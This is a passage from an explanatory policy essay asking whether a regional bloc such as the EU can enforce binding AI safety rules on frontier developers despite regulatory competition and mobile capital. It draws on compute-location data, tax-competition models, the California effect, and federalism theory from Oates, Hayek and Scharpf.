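# Can a regional bloc impose binding AI safety rules against competitive pressure and capital mobility?

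## Regional blocs, binding rules and the stages of AI development

A regional bloc is a group of neighbouring states with common institutions, such as the European Union (EU), the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or Mercosur in South America. The powers of these institutions vary widely. Most blocs coordinate governments that remain free to act independently, but the EU also makes law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

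AI safety rules are meant to prevent severe harm from advanced models, such as help with building weapons, attacks on computer networks, or systems that act outside their developers' control. A typical rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it. Complying takes time and money, and a government that adopts such rules alone may fear losing investment, firms or influence to a more permissive country. Common rules stop the members of a bloc from undercutting one another, but they do not bind countries outside it, where, in the EU's case, most frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) takes place.

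Whether a bloc can bind AI developers under this pressure involves three separate questions. The first is whether it can make the rule while its members compete for investment with each other and with the rest of the world. The second is whether it can make firms obey, including firms whose staff and computers are abroad. The third is whether obedience inside the bloc's market lowers the risk, given that a model can do harm across borders. A bloc might pass a law that firms ignore, or one that they obey but that doesn't restrict the dangerous activity.

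### Treaty organisations and supranational bodies

An ordinary treaty organisation depends on each member consenting to each obligation. Governments negotiate a text, each decides whether to ratify it, and a government that dislikes a later decision can usually block it or stay out. The secretariat can convene meetings and publish reports, but only the member states' own authorities can order a company to do anything. ASEAN largely works this way, since its charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus.

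A supranational body is an institution whose decisions bind its member states, and sometimes their firms and citizens directly, without each state's consent to each decision. The states consent once, to the treaty that creates the body, and after that a government that loses a vote must apply the result. When the body sets AI rules by majority vote, a single government that hopes to attract developers with lax rules has no veto, though it may still find allies. If the rules bind firms directly, a company must comply from the day they apply, whether or not a national parliament has passed its own law.

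An institution can be supranational in some fields and not in others. The EU decides on product safety by majority but needs unanimity for most tax and foreign policy questions. Supranational authority also depends on the members' continued consent, because a state can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

### What makes a rule binding

A rule binds a developer in practice when it creates a legal duty, someone can detect a breach, and the sanction is severe. A voluntary pledge creates no legal duty. If nobody can check compliance, the rule depends on the developer's goodwill, and if the penalty is trivial, the developer can break the rule and accept the penalty even when the regulator detects the breach.

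Detection and sanction work together, as a simple calculation shows. Let C be what compliance costs a developer, p the probability that the regulator detects a breach, and S what the developer loses if it does. A developer that looks only at money will comply when

p × S > C.

If compliance costs €10 million, the sanction must exceed €50 million when the regulator detects one breach in five, and €500 million when it detects one in fifty. The formula leaves out reputation and the many firms that obey the law as a matter of course, but it shows why a large fine can fail to deter when the regulator detects few breaches. S is the loss the developer actually suffers, so a fine that the regulator cannot collect, because the company has no assets or sales within reach, adds almost nothing to it.

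The duty itself needs a legal basis, which is harder to find when the developer is foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two relevant principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Several governments can therefore claim authority over one data centre: the state where it stands, the state where its operator has its headquarters, and the state whose citizens' data it holds. Richardson and colleagues add that claiming jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. An EU rule for an American developer has to rest on what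 the company does or causes in Europe, while the United States can invoke both principles.

### The stages at which a rule can apply

Development begins with training. The developer runs a large body of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its "weights") until the model predicts the data well. Further training with examples and feedback then turns it into a usable assistant. The result is a file that the developer can copy. Training usually happens in the United States, with China second, because the companies that train models and most of the large chip clusters are there. The European think tank interface notes that most frontier laboratories are based in the United States, where they drive the construction of AI data centres, and that Europe has too few of them to create the demand that large clusters need.

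Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check whether the model can help with dangerous tasks and whether its safeguards work. The model normally stays on servers that the developer controls, so testing tends to happen in the developer's home country, although outside evaluators can work remotely from anywhere.

Internal use means a developer using its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it. Staff may have the model write software or help with research on the next model. This too happens mostly where the developer's staff work, and it involves no sales or customers through which a foreign regulator might learn of it.

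Release, by contrast, occurs in every country where the developer offers the model. A developer may let customers use the model over the internet while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release). EU law uses the term "placing on the market" for first making a model or system available in the EU, and this triggers most duties on model providers.

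Customers can use an AI model wherever they are, though the computation behind an answer may run in another country. Much of it can run inside the EU, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the companies with cloud facilities (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). If the model is open-weight, customers can also run it on their own machines and alter it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that this separates use from the cloud services where it could be monitored.

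For the EU, release and customer use happen largely at home, while training, testing and internal use happen largely abroad. Lawyers distinguish between product rules, which govern what a company may sell in a market regardless of where it was made, and process rules, which govern how a company makes something and normally bind only those who make it in the territory. A bloc can try to reach the earlier stages with a product rule by making proper testing a condition of sale. But that gives it no direct control over a model that the developer never offers there. Such a model can still cause harm, for instance if thieves copy the weights or the developer's staff misuse it.

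### Where the computing is

Computing capacity is the usual measure of where frontier development can happen, because training a leading model takes a great many advanced chips. The latest estimates put most of the world's AI computing power in the United States. In October 2026 *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the US share at 72% and China's at about 10%. Those are shares of the AI computing power added since 2022, which Epoch estimated from customs records and China's own chip production. *Tomorrow's market today*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, cites an estimate by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, of about 5% for the EU and 78% for the United States in 2026.

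As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China (GPUs are the chips on which most AI runs). These older figures still circulate widely, and Gomes repeated them in April 2026. The difference between 15% and the newer 10% does not show that China's share has fallen by a third, because the 15% counts clusters that researchers could find, while the 10% is based on trade and production data for chips. The figures for China are also the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, treats them as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. Smuggling makes them more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, and the middle of that range would be roughly a third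 of all the computing China has.

The estimate of the American share is more reliable, because a count based on different evidence gives a similar figure. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of data centres and identified those built for AI, partly from direct evidence and partly from features such as power density and liquid cooling. They found 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, were in the United States.

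Many countries can run a finished AI model for customers, but few can train one at the frontier. Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found public cloud facilities with GPUs in 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these facilities, and the rest of the world had 52. These counts are consistent with the division between running and training models, though they don't account for the size of each facility or how much work it could do.

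The location of AI computing also differs from its ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States by investment value, and 56% of those with a reported AI purpose. Their data end in 2024, include projects that were only planned, and name no operator for 36% of the total value, so the true share could be a good deal higher. The EU's 5% therefore includes computing that American companies run. European law still applies to that computing, since the territorial principle covers a data centre in Frankfurt whoever owns it,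 but Washington has a claim to jurisdiction as well.

Models follow the same pattern as chips. Keynes observes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* that just one of the 64 top large language models is European.

### What can move, and how fast

Capital mobility is how easily investment, firms, skilled people and computing move between jurisdictions. They move at very different speeds, and a threat to leave means something different for each.

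Uncommitted investment money moves fastest, since a fund can redirect it within days at little cost. Once it has been spent on buildings and cables, it can hardly move. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, and describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract developers. European AI firms also depend on investors who are already abroad. Gadget's *Europe is invisible AI giant, but…* reports that 73% of lead investors in late-stage European AI companies are American, a figure from the investment company Prosus and the data firm Dealroom. Prosus uses the figure to argue for more European investment, so the figure deserves some caution.

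A company can move its headquarters in months. Shareholders have to approve the change, lawyers have to transfer contracts, and tax authorities may tax the company's unrealised gains. The company may move little more than its registered address and some senior managers, leaving its laboratories and servers where they were. The move changes which state can invoke the nationality principle, but not whether the company sells in the EU.

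Skilled people also take months to move, and much of the burden falls on them, because they have to arrange visas, schools and a partner's job, and sometimes learn a new language. Companies often avoid the problem by opening an office where the people already live, so that they can work for a foreign developer without leaving their country. Prosus and Dealroom count about 325,000 AI professionals in Europe, the same number as in the United States, and find that six of the fifteen largest employers of AI professionals in Europe are big American technology companies.

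Computing capacity takes years to build, although it can be rented quickly. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, says that a data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his figures in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心* (冯, 2026). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants special zones for such projects, writes that permits in the EU often take more than 48 months. That is longer than Draghi's figure for the whole build, and it probably describes the slower cases. Power can be the tightest limit. According to Xie and colleagues, a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, whereas a developer can install gas turbines on site within weeks, but with higher emissions.

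A developer that rents computing power abroad doesn't have to wait for a data centre to be built, because it can send its data and software to an existing cluster over a network. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner. This gives it legal access to chips that American export controls keep out of China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* notes that the location of a cluster does not necessarily determine who uses it. A country with a strict rule on training might therefore lose the next training run quite soon, if there is spare capacity to rent elsewhere. The data centre itself would stay, and its owner would look for other customers. The risk of losing a data centre is greatest before construction starts, while the investor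 can still choose another site.

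## Why states competing for capital may weaken their rules

Regulatory competition occurs when states adjust their rules to attract or keep mobile firms and investment, such as a data centre whose owner has not yet chosen a site. In its harmful form, called a race to the bottom, every state ends up with weaker rules than it would choose if all of them decided together. Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about when competition becomes harmful. Their models mostly concern taxes, schools and pollution, so how well they apply to AI depends on which of their assumptions hold for it.

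### When competition between governments works well

The classic case for competition between governments comes from Tiebout (1956), *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, which proposed that people reveal which public services they want by moving between towns. Governments find this hard to learn otherwise, because anyone who expects to pay for a service has a reason to understate its value. Parents choose a suburb that spends heavily on schools, golfers choose one with a municipal course, and each town ends up with residents who like what it provides. Officials also have to keep costs down, since voters can easily compare their taxes with those of similar towns.

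Tiebout needed seven assumptions to get this result. People move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and don't need to live near a job because they live on dividends. Each town has an ideal size, which depends on something fixed, such as the length of its beach. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.

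Tiebout doubted the last assumption. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers when its neighbour has poor policing. He wrote that where such effects are large, "some form of integration may be indicated". AI safety looks like one of these cases, because a model built under lax rules can harm people in strict countries. Developers also differ from Tiebout's residents, who live with the policies of the town they choose. A developer that moves to avoid a safety rule saves the cost of complying and leaves much of the risk with the public.

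In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab (1988) found that competition for capital can also produce efficient regulation. In their model, local officials set an environmental standard and a tax or subsidy on mobile capital, which they want to attract because it raises wages. If all residents are workers with the same interests and decide by majority vote, they choose a zero tax on capital and the efficient standard, at which the amount they would pay for slightly cleaner air equals its cost to society. The intuition is that the same people earn the wages and breathe the air, so they weigh both.

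Oates and Schwab's result that competition for capital can be efficient fails when residents' interests differ, because a majority can then choose a standard that suits itself. It also fails when officials tax capital, because they then have a reason to relax the standard to attract factories that bring in revenue. According to *On Efficiency of Decentralized Environmental Regulation*, the result is also unlikely to hold if permission to pollute directly benefits mobile firms. Oates and Schwab also assumed many small jurisdictions, none of which can affect the return that capital earns elsewhere. *Environmental Standards in a Large Open Economy* extends the model to an economy big enough to affect that return, and finds that competition can still be efficient, but only with a carefully chosen, nonzero tax on capital.

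Two of the original conditions do not hold for AI. European governments tax company profits, so they have a revenue reason to relax rules, and a dangerous model can cause harm outside the country where its developer works.

### How mobile capital leads to too little protection

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, showed how governments can all provide too little even when each acts sensibly. They modelled a country of many small, identical jurisdictions that share a fixed stock of capital. Capital moves freely between them, so it earns the same return after tax, r, everywhere. Each government pays for public services, P, with a tax T on each unit of capital K and with a head tax H, a flat charge on residents:

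P = TK + H.

The model caps the head tax, so a government that wants more services has to tax capital more. Firms invest until the output of the last unit of capital just covers its return and the tax, r + T. A higher tax therefore drives some capital out. Let φ be the amount of capital that a government expects to lose for each unit it adds to the tax. It will expand services until

U_P / U_C = 1 / (1 − Tφ/K).

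The left side is the value to residents of one more unit of public services, measured in private consumption. Producing that unit takes one unit of consumption, so the best level of services is where the ratio equals 1. But the right side is above 1 whenever the government taxes capital and expects the tax to drive some away. If a 10% rise in the tax would drive out 2% of the capital, Tφ/K is 0.2 and the ratio is 1.25. The government then stops expanding services even though another euro of them would be worth €1.25 to residents.

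If every jurisdiction in the country raises its tax together, none loses the capital it expected to lose, because capital has nowhere else to go. The owners of capital absorb the tax through a lower return. But no government can count on the others to follow, so all of them hold back.

An AI safety rule resembles this tax because it makes investment more expensive for the developer, and the safety it provides resembles the public service. The analogy is loose because a rule raises no revenue. The result depends on the assumptions. If governments could levy an unlimited head tax, they would not tax capital and would provide the right amount of public services. Zodrow and Mieszkowski also note that governments using head taxes would tend to provide too much if people rather than capital were mobile and a larger population made services cheaper per head. When the services go to firms instead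 of residents, a tighter cap on the head tax could, in unusual conditions, raise spending.

*Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) gives one estimate of how large the loss might be. Its calibrated model of many communities with mobile households shows large inefficiencies when the communities rely on property taxes. Head taxes could have avoided them. The model concerns households choosing where to live, so its numbers don't carry over to AI firms.

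The assumption that matters most for a regional bloc is that the stock of capital is fixed. Capital can leave the EU, so its members can't remove the threat of exit simply by acting together.

### Two states and an outsider

A small example shows what joint legislation can and cannot do. Two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules. Strict rules are worth 4 to the state that adopts them. If only one state is strict, investment worth 6 moves from that state to the lax one. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

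| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| **A lax** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

If state B is strict, state A gets 6 from lax rules and 4 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets 0 from lax rules and −2 from strict ones. Lax rules are better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 0, although each would get 4 if both were strict. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

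The dilemma exists because the investment at stake is worth more than the protection. If a strict state lost only 3, it would do better to stay strict whatever its neighbour did, getting 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour was strict and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour was lax. Mobile capital therefore starts a race to weaken rules only if the loss of investment is large compared with what the rules achieve.

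If A and B legislate jointly while a third state stays lax, they no longer lose investment to each other, but each may lose some to the outsider. If each loses x, joint strict rules are worth 4 − x to each member, compared with 0 if everyone stays lax. Members therefore gain from strict rules only if x is below 4. With a loss of 5, for example, each would be worse off by 1.

The example counts only the benefit each state receives. If strict rules also protect people in other countries, as AI safety rules may, their total benefit is larger, but a government that considers only its own citizens will ignore the benefit to others.

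### Product rules, process rules and the California effect

How much investment members lose to outsiders depends largely on whether they adopt a product rule or a process rule. A process rule on factories raises costs only for local factories. Scharpf (2000), in *Democratic Legitimacy under Conditions of Regulatory Competition*, points out that European producers can move to the most attractive location in the internal market without losing access to customers at home.

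American states faced this problem over child labour in the early twentieth century. A state that banned it would have raised its own factories' costs, and under the Supreme Court's reading of the constitution, it could not keep out goods made by children elsewhere. In an essay reprinted in *Community and Autonomy*, Scharpf describes the resulting competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The states escaped it only after the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to take on social policy during the New Deal of the 1930s.

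Under a product rule, a firm gains nothing by moving its factory, and local producers face no special disadvantage at home. Scharpf found that EU governments often accepted the demands of high-standard countries on the safety and environmental standards of industrial products in return for uniform conditions and free access to the whole market.

Agreement on process rules is harder because poorer members may be unable to afford the standard that richer ones want. Scharpf proposed that the rich members bind themselves to a high standard and the poorer ones to a lower one. He reasoned that competition is fiercest between countries that make the same goods at similar levels of productivity. He thought two standards would work for pollution, where all countries want roughly the same thing if they can afford it, but not for industrial relations, where national institutions differ too much.

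Scharpf (1999) argues in *Governing in Europe* that European law is effective at stopping governments from obstructing the movement of goods, services, capital and people, but political disagreement impedes common rules to replace the national ones. Governments find it hardest to agree on social policy, industrial relations and the taxation of mobile capital, where they also face the most competition.

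Strict product rules can even spread to lax jurisdictions. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). US federal law let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them rather than give up such a large market. Other states, and later the federal government, adopted many of the same limits. Once a firm has paid to meet a strict standard, it has less reason to oppose that standard elsewhere, and may even favour it as a burden on rivals that haven't yet complied. Developing countries that export more cars and parts to strict markets also tend to have stricter emissions standards, which is consistent with Vogel's mechanism but doesn't prove that exports were the cause. The mechanism requires a market that producers can't afford to lose and officials who can keep non-compliant products out. When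 EU rules spread abroad in this way, it is called the Brussels effect.

A rule on AI training can apply to models trained in the EU or to models sold there. Suppose that safety tests during training cost a developer in Paris €10 million a year, and that its European sales earn €200 million. If the rule covers only training inside the EU, the developer can train in London, save the €10 million and keep its European customers. If the EU instead requires every model sold there to have passed the tests, moving to London saves nothing, because the developer could avoid the tests only by giving up the €200 million.

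In the example with the outsider, a condition of sale therefore nearly eliminates the loss from relocation. The members could still lose access to models whose developers decide European sales aren't worth the cost of compliance. They could also lose investors who expect the rule to hurt a European start-up, which sells mostly at home, more than an American rival with customers worldwide.

### Evidence from pollution, tax and labour rules

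The theory does not settle how strongly investment responds to regulation. Millimet (2014), in *Environmental Federalism*, complained that the debate over which level of government should control pollution relied heavily on anecdote and intuition. Still, there is a good deal of evidence, and it differs by type of rule.

Investment responds to differences in regulation when firms can move within a single market. US counties with air pollution above federal limits had to regulate their factories more strictly. In a 2002 paper, the American economist Michael Greenstone compared polluting industries in those counties with the same industries in cleaner ones between 1972 and 1987. The strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs, $37 billion of capital and $75 billion of output relative to the others. The national loss was smaller if some of that production moved to the cleaner counties. A process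 rule encourages such moves, and factories that moved could still sell to the whole American market.

The effects across national borders look smaller. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed research on how environmental regulation affects competitiveness and concluded that it generally has little effect. For most industries, the cost of controlling pollution matters less than wages, energy and access to customers.

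Governments haven't raced to weaken their environmental rules either. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) tracked the environmental policies of 24 industrialised countries from 1970 to 2000. The policies became much more alike, mainly because of international agreements and because governments learned from one another. Regulatory competition did not seem to matter. Holzinger and Knill (2004) gave two reasons why the predicted race might not happen. First, states can often keep out foreign products on health or environmental grounds, and product standards are more likely to rise than to fall. Second, voters' demand for clean air may outweigh the pressure from industry.

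Tax competition is better documented. The average company tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001. Using data from 21 of these countries between 1982 and 1999, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) found that governments responded to each other's taxes, above all to the headline rate and the average rate that a new investment would face. Those rates matter most to a company deciding where to put a plant or office. Unlike a typical safety rule, though, a profits tax is something a company can sometimes avoid by moving profits on paper without moving the factory.

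Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that labour standards in one country tended to fall when they fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, which suggests that a government can compete by keeping a strict law but enforcing it weakly. The findings are consistent with a race to the bottom, but improvements could also spread between countries in the same way.

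These studies are evidence against a general race to the bottom, but they don't show that competition is harmless. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, no capital moves in the end, and in the two-state example, neither state loses investment once both have lax rules. Researchers who looked only for departing firms would find none in either case, even though both governments had chosen weaker rules than they wanted. Studies that track the rules themselves are more informative, but a strict rule that a government considered and dropped is hard to observe.

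AI safety rules may resemble either pollution control or company tax in this respect, depending on how much they cost. Tests and paperwork are cheap compared with the chips for a frontier model. A rule that delays a release by months could cost far more, especially if a rival releases first. Technology investors' reaction to the EU's privacy law is a closer comparison than the behavior of factories in the 1970s.

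### Whether AI firms would leave

Companies have often warned that regulation will hurt AI development, but few of these warnings are about companies relocating to escape safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which disputes the view that countries must give up safety oversight to win a technological race, examines what American developers told the White House when it requested ideas on AI policy in March 2025. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that rules made by individual American states could weaken competitiveness and national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Both companies argued that rules would slow them down where they already operated.

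Of the submissions that Abiri quotes, only Anthropic's mentions relocation. In a discussion of energy supply, the company warned that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", and added that authoritarian governments were already courting them. Because the warning was about energy, it is little evidence of how a developer would respond to mandatory safety tests.

The best-known threat against the EU came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. This one case is weak evidence, because the final law differed from the draft he was criticising. He was also threatening to withdraw a product, which would cost OpenAI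 its European sales. A developer that only moves its training elsewhere keeps those sales, so the ease of moving a training run is weak evidence of whether a threat to withdraw is credible.

Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Clear rules can help an investor who would otherwise face unpredictable lawsuits. But as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. Porter and van der Linde (1995), for example, argue that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that repay part or all of the cost of compliance. Such research gives reason to doubt that safety rules must drive AI developers away, but it can't establish that the rules attract them. A rule that pays for itself in car manufacturing also might not do so in AI.

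There is better evidence that governments act on the fear of falling behind. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the United States should beat China through innovation rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump had by then revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements onerous. China also loosened its rules in 2023, when it dropped a draft requirement that all generative AI be licensed before release. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. The loosening was only partial, however, because the final measures kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri also cautions that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts.

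## The theoretical case for supranational polities and the case against

States that legislate together no longer need to fear losing investment to each other, as the example of two states and an outsider showed. But populations that want different things then have to live under one rule, and each has less say over it. Economists and political theorists have long disagreed about when the trade-off is worthwhile. Much of their writing is about the EU or a federation that the writer hoped to see.

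### Spillovers and the cost of one rule

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for local decisions in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He considered a public good that people use only where they live, such as street lighting, and assumed that a central government could supply it no more cheaply than local ones. His decentralisation theorem is that having each local government supply the efficient amount for its own residents is always at least as good as supplying any single amount everywhere. The two arrangements work equally well if every town wants the same amount of lighting, but if towns differ, a uniform amount is too much for some and too little for others.

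The theorem can fail when benefits or harms cross borders, or when a larger government can do the job more cheaply. In *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016) start from a similar result for taxes and ask whether the EU should have its own tax. Oates also assumed that a central government treats everyone alike. He saw this as close to a definition, since a centre that copied every local variation would in effect be a federation. In 2003, the economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped this assumption and modelled a central legislature that could give each district a different amount. They found that central provision could still do badly, because a bare majority of districts might spend the common budget on themselves.

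Olson (1969) argued in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* that a government's boundary should be drawn so that, as Feld puts it in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the people who benefit from a public service, pay for it and decide on it are the same group. A town that cleans its river also helps the towns downstream, but it will clean too little, because its own voters bear the whole cost. A government can also be too large. If a flood wall protects one valley and the whole country votes on it and pays for it, the majority may refuse, even when the wall is worth more to the valley than it costs the country. Taken strictly, the principle requires a separate government for every public good that serves a different area. Real governments handle many tasks, so their borders fit some of them badly.

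Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore turned the question of size into a model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). Imagine people spread evenly along a line, where distance stands for differences in what they want from government. Each country has one government at its midpoint, which costs k however many people share the bill. A citizen loses a for each unit of distance from that midpoint. In a country of size s, the average distance is s/4, so the cost per person is

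k/s + as/4.

The first term falls as the country grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when s = 2√(k/a). If disagreement does four times as much harm, the best size halves. Alesina and Spolaore found that when people can vote on borders and nobody compensates the losers, countries end up about 30% smaller than the best size. People who live far from the government pay the same tax as everyone else but benefit least from what the government provides, so they are the first to want to leave.

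Open trade changes this calculation, because a small country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large home market. A common market therefore makes small states more viable. It also makes each state's rules affect its neighbours more, and these spillovers are the main economic reason for making rules together.

According to *Optimal fiscal federalism*, Oates saw a federal structure as a balance between these two kinds of waste: too much uniformity from the centre, and too little attention to neighbours from local governments. A simple version shows when a common rule is the better choice. Suppose that moving x units away from the strictness a state prefers costs it x², and that each unit of strictness in one state is worth g to the other members together. A state deciding alone picks the level it prefers. If it counted the others' gains, it would go on until the next unit cost it as much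 as the others gained, which happens g/2 units further on. With separate rules, every state is therefore too lax by g/2. The best common rule corrects this on average, but it still misses each member's best level by the difference between that member's preference and the average. Let σ be the standard deviation of the members' preferences. A common rule is better when

g/2 > σ.

In other words, the members should centralise when the spillovers that they would otherwise ignore are large compared with their disagreements.

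If two states prefer strictness of 2 and 6, σ is 2. The table shows their combined loss, measured from the best possible outcome, when spillovers are weak (g = 2) and strong (g = 6).

| Arrangement | Weak spillovers | Strong spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 18 |
| Best common rule | 8 | 8 |
| Best common minimum | 1 | 8 |

A common minimum that states may exceed does at least as well as either alternative, because it raises the lax state's standard while letting the strict state keep its own. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a similar result for public services. When citizens care that people elsewhere get enough of a service, a central minimum with local additions is the most efficient of the systems it compares, for a relevant range of preferences. But the advantage depends on the strict state keeping its higher standard. If it drops to the minimum for fear of losing investment,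 the loss in the weak-spillover case rises from 1 to 16, twice the loss under the common rule.

Passing the test also doesn't make every member better off. With strong spillovers, the best common rule is 7. The state that preferred 2 loses 25 by adopting it and gains only 6 from its neighbour's extra strictness, a net loss of 19. Its neighbour has a net gain of 29, so together they gain 10, but the first state will vote against the rule unless its neighbour compensates it.

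### Hayek's prediction of less government

In *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a federation of democracies would regulate less than its members had separately, and he welcomed this. He started from the premise that the main purpose of federation is peace. Tariffs and separate currencies make whole nations gain and lose together, so economic quarrels keep setting the same peoples against each other. To last, a federation must therefore let goods, people and money move freely.

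Free movement then limits what each state can do. A state cannot raise the price of its farmers' wheat if wheat from the rest of the union is cheaper. Its factory rules run into the problem American states had with child labour, which Hayek mentioned too. It also has to avoid taxes that would drive capital or labour away.

Hayek thought that the federal government mostly could not take over these tasks, because its citizens would lack the shared values and sympathies that make people accept sacrifices for compatriots. He doubted that French peasants would pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry. Regions at different levels of wealth would also want different laws. A limit on working hours might be popular in a rich region and harmful in a poor one. Some powers would therefore belong to neither the states nor the federation, and there would be "less government all round".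 The federation would still need the power to stop states from disguising protectionism as sanitary rules or inspection fees, even in areas where it could not make laws itself.

Hayek still wanted the federation to maintain a lasting general framework of rules for competition and to provide services that markets could not. He ruled out aid to particular industries and day-to-day direction of the economy.

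The EU's history supports the first half of his argument. Member states have given up tariffs against each other, most have given up their own currencies, and all accept limits on subsidies to domestic firms. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has struck down many national rules that kept out foreign goods. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, it told Germany to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur that was weaker than German law required.

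The second half has fared worse. The Common Agricultural Policy made consumers and taxpayers support farmers in other countries, and took most of the European budget in the 1980s. Hayek thought the citizens of a federation would refuse a very similar sacrifice. In 1993 the member states adopted a directive limiting the average working week to 48 hours, although workers can agree to exceed it where national law allows. Britain challenged the directive in court and lost on almost every point. The EU has since passed detailed laws on chemicals, carbon emissions and personal data. In *What Does the European Union Do?* (2005), Alesina, Ignazio Angeloni and Ludger Schuknecht found that European policymaking had increased sharply over 30 years, and that the areas that had recently expanded most were the ones furthest from the original aim of a free market.

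Hayek's forecast was more accurate about taxing and spending than about regulation. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, and company taxes, pensions and unemployment benefits remain national. He generalised from tariffs, which help one industry at the expense of all the others. A limit on a toxic chemical needs much less solidarity, because it protects people in every member state. The firms that make the chemical bear most of the immediate cost, and very little of it falls on the common budget.

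### Why removing barriers is easier than agreeing rules

Scharpf explains the same pattern through institutions instead of sentiment. He distinguishes "negative integration", the removal of national barriers, from "positive integration", the making of common rules. Negative integration needs few new political decisions because the treaties already forbid most restrictions on trade. A single firm can complain to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer applies throughout the union. The Cassis de Dijon ruling needed no vote by governments, whereas a common standard for liqueur would have needed a Commission proposal and the consent of enough governments, each with its own distillers to consider.

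In a 1988 article, Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap", in which a few governments can preserve a policy long after most members have come to dislike it, because changing it requires unanimity or near-unanimity. This is usually considered a flaw of the EU, since it makes new rules slow to pass and weak. But it also protects an existing strict rule, because opponents need the same broad agreement to repeal it.

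Hayek's essay describes a similar asymmetry, since he expected a federation to prevent national rules more easily than it made its own. The EU has done both, but where governments disagree deeply, the Court has sometimes removed national protection without any common rule replacing it. Scharpf regarded this as a failure of democracy, whereas Hayek would have thought it necessary to keep the union together.

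### Habermas and politics at the scale of markets

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that citizens can govern markets only if their political institutions extend as far as the markets do. Habermas (2012), in *Die Krise der Europäischen Union im Lichte einer Konstitutionalisierung des Völkerrechts*, defines democracy as a system in which the people bound by a law also make it. They must all be able to take part, majority votes must follow open discussion, and the state they control must be able to change the conditions in which they live. If voters can choose any tax policy but every policy drives out the investment they depend on, the vote gives them little control.

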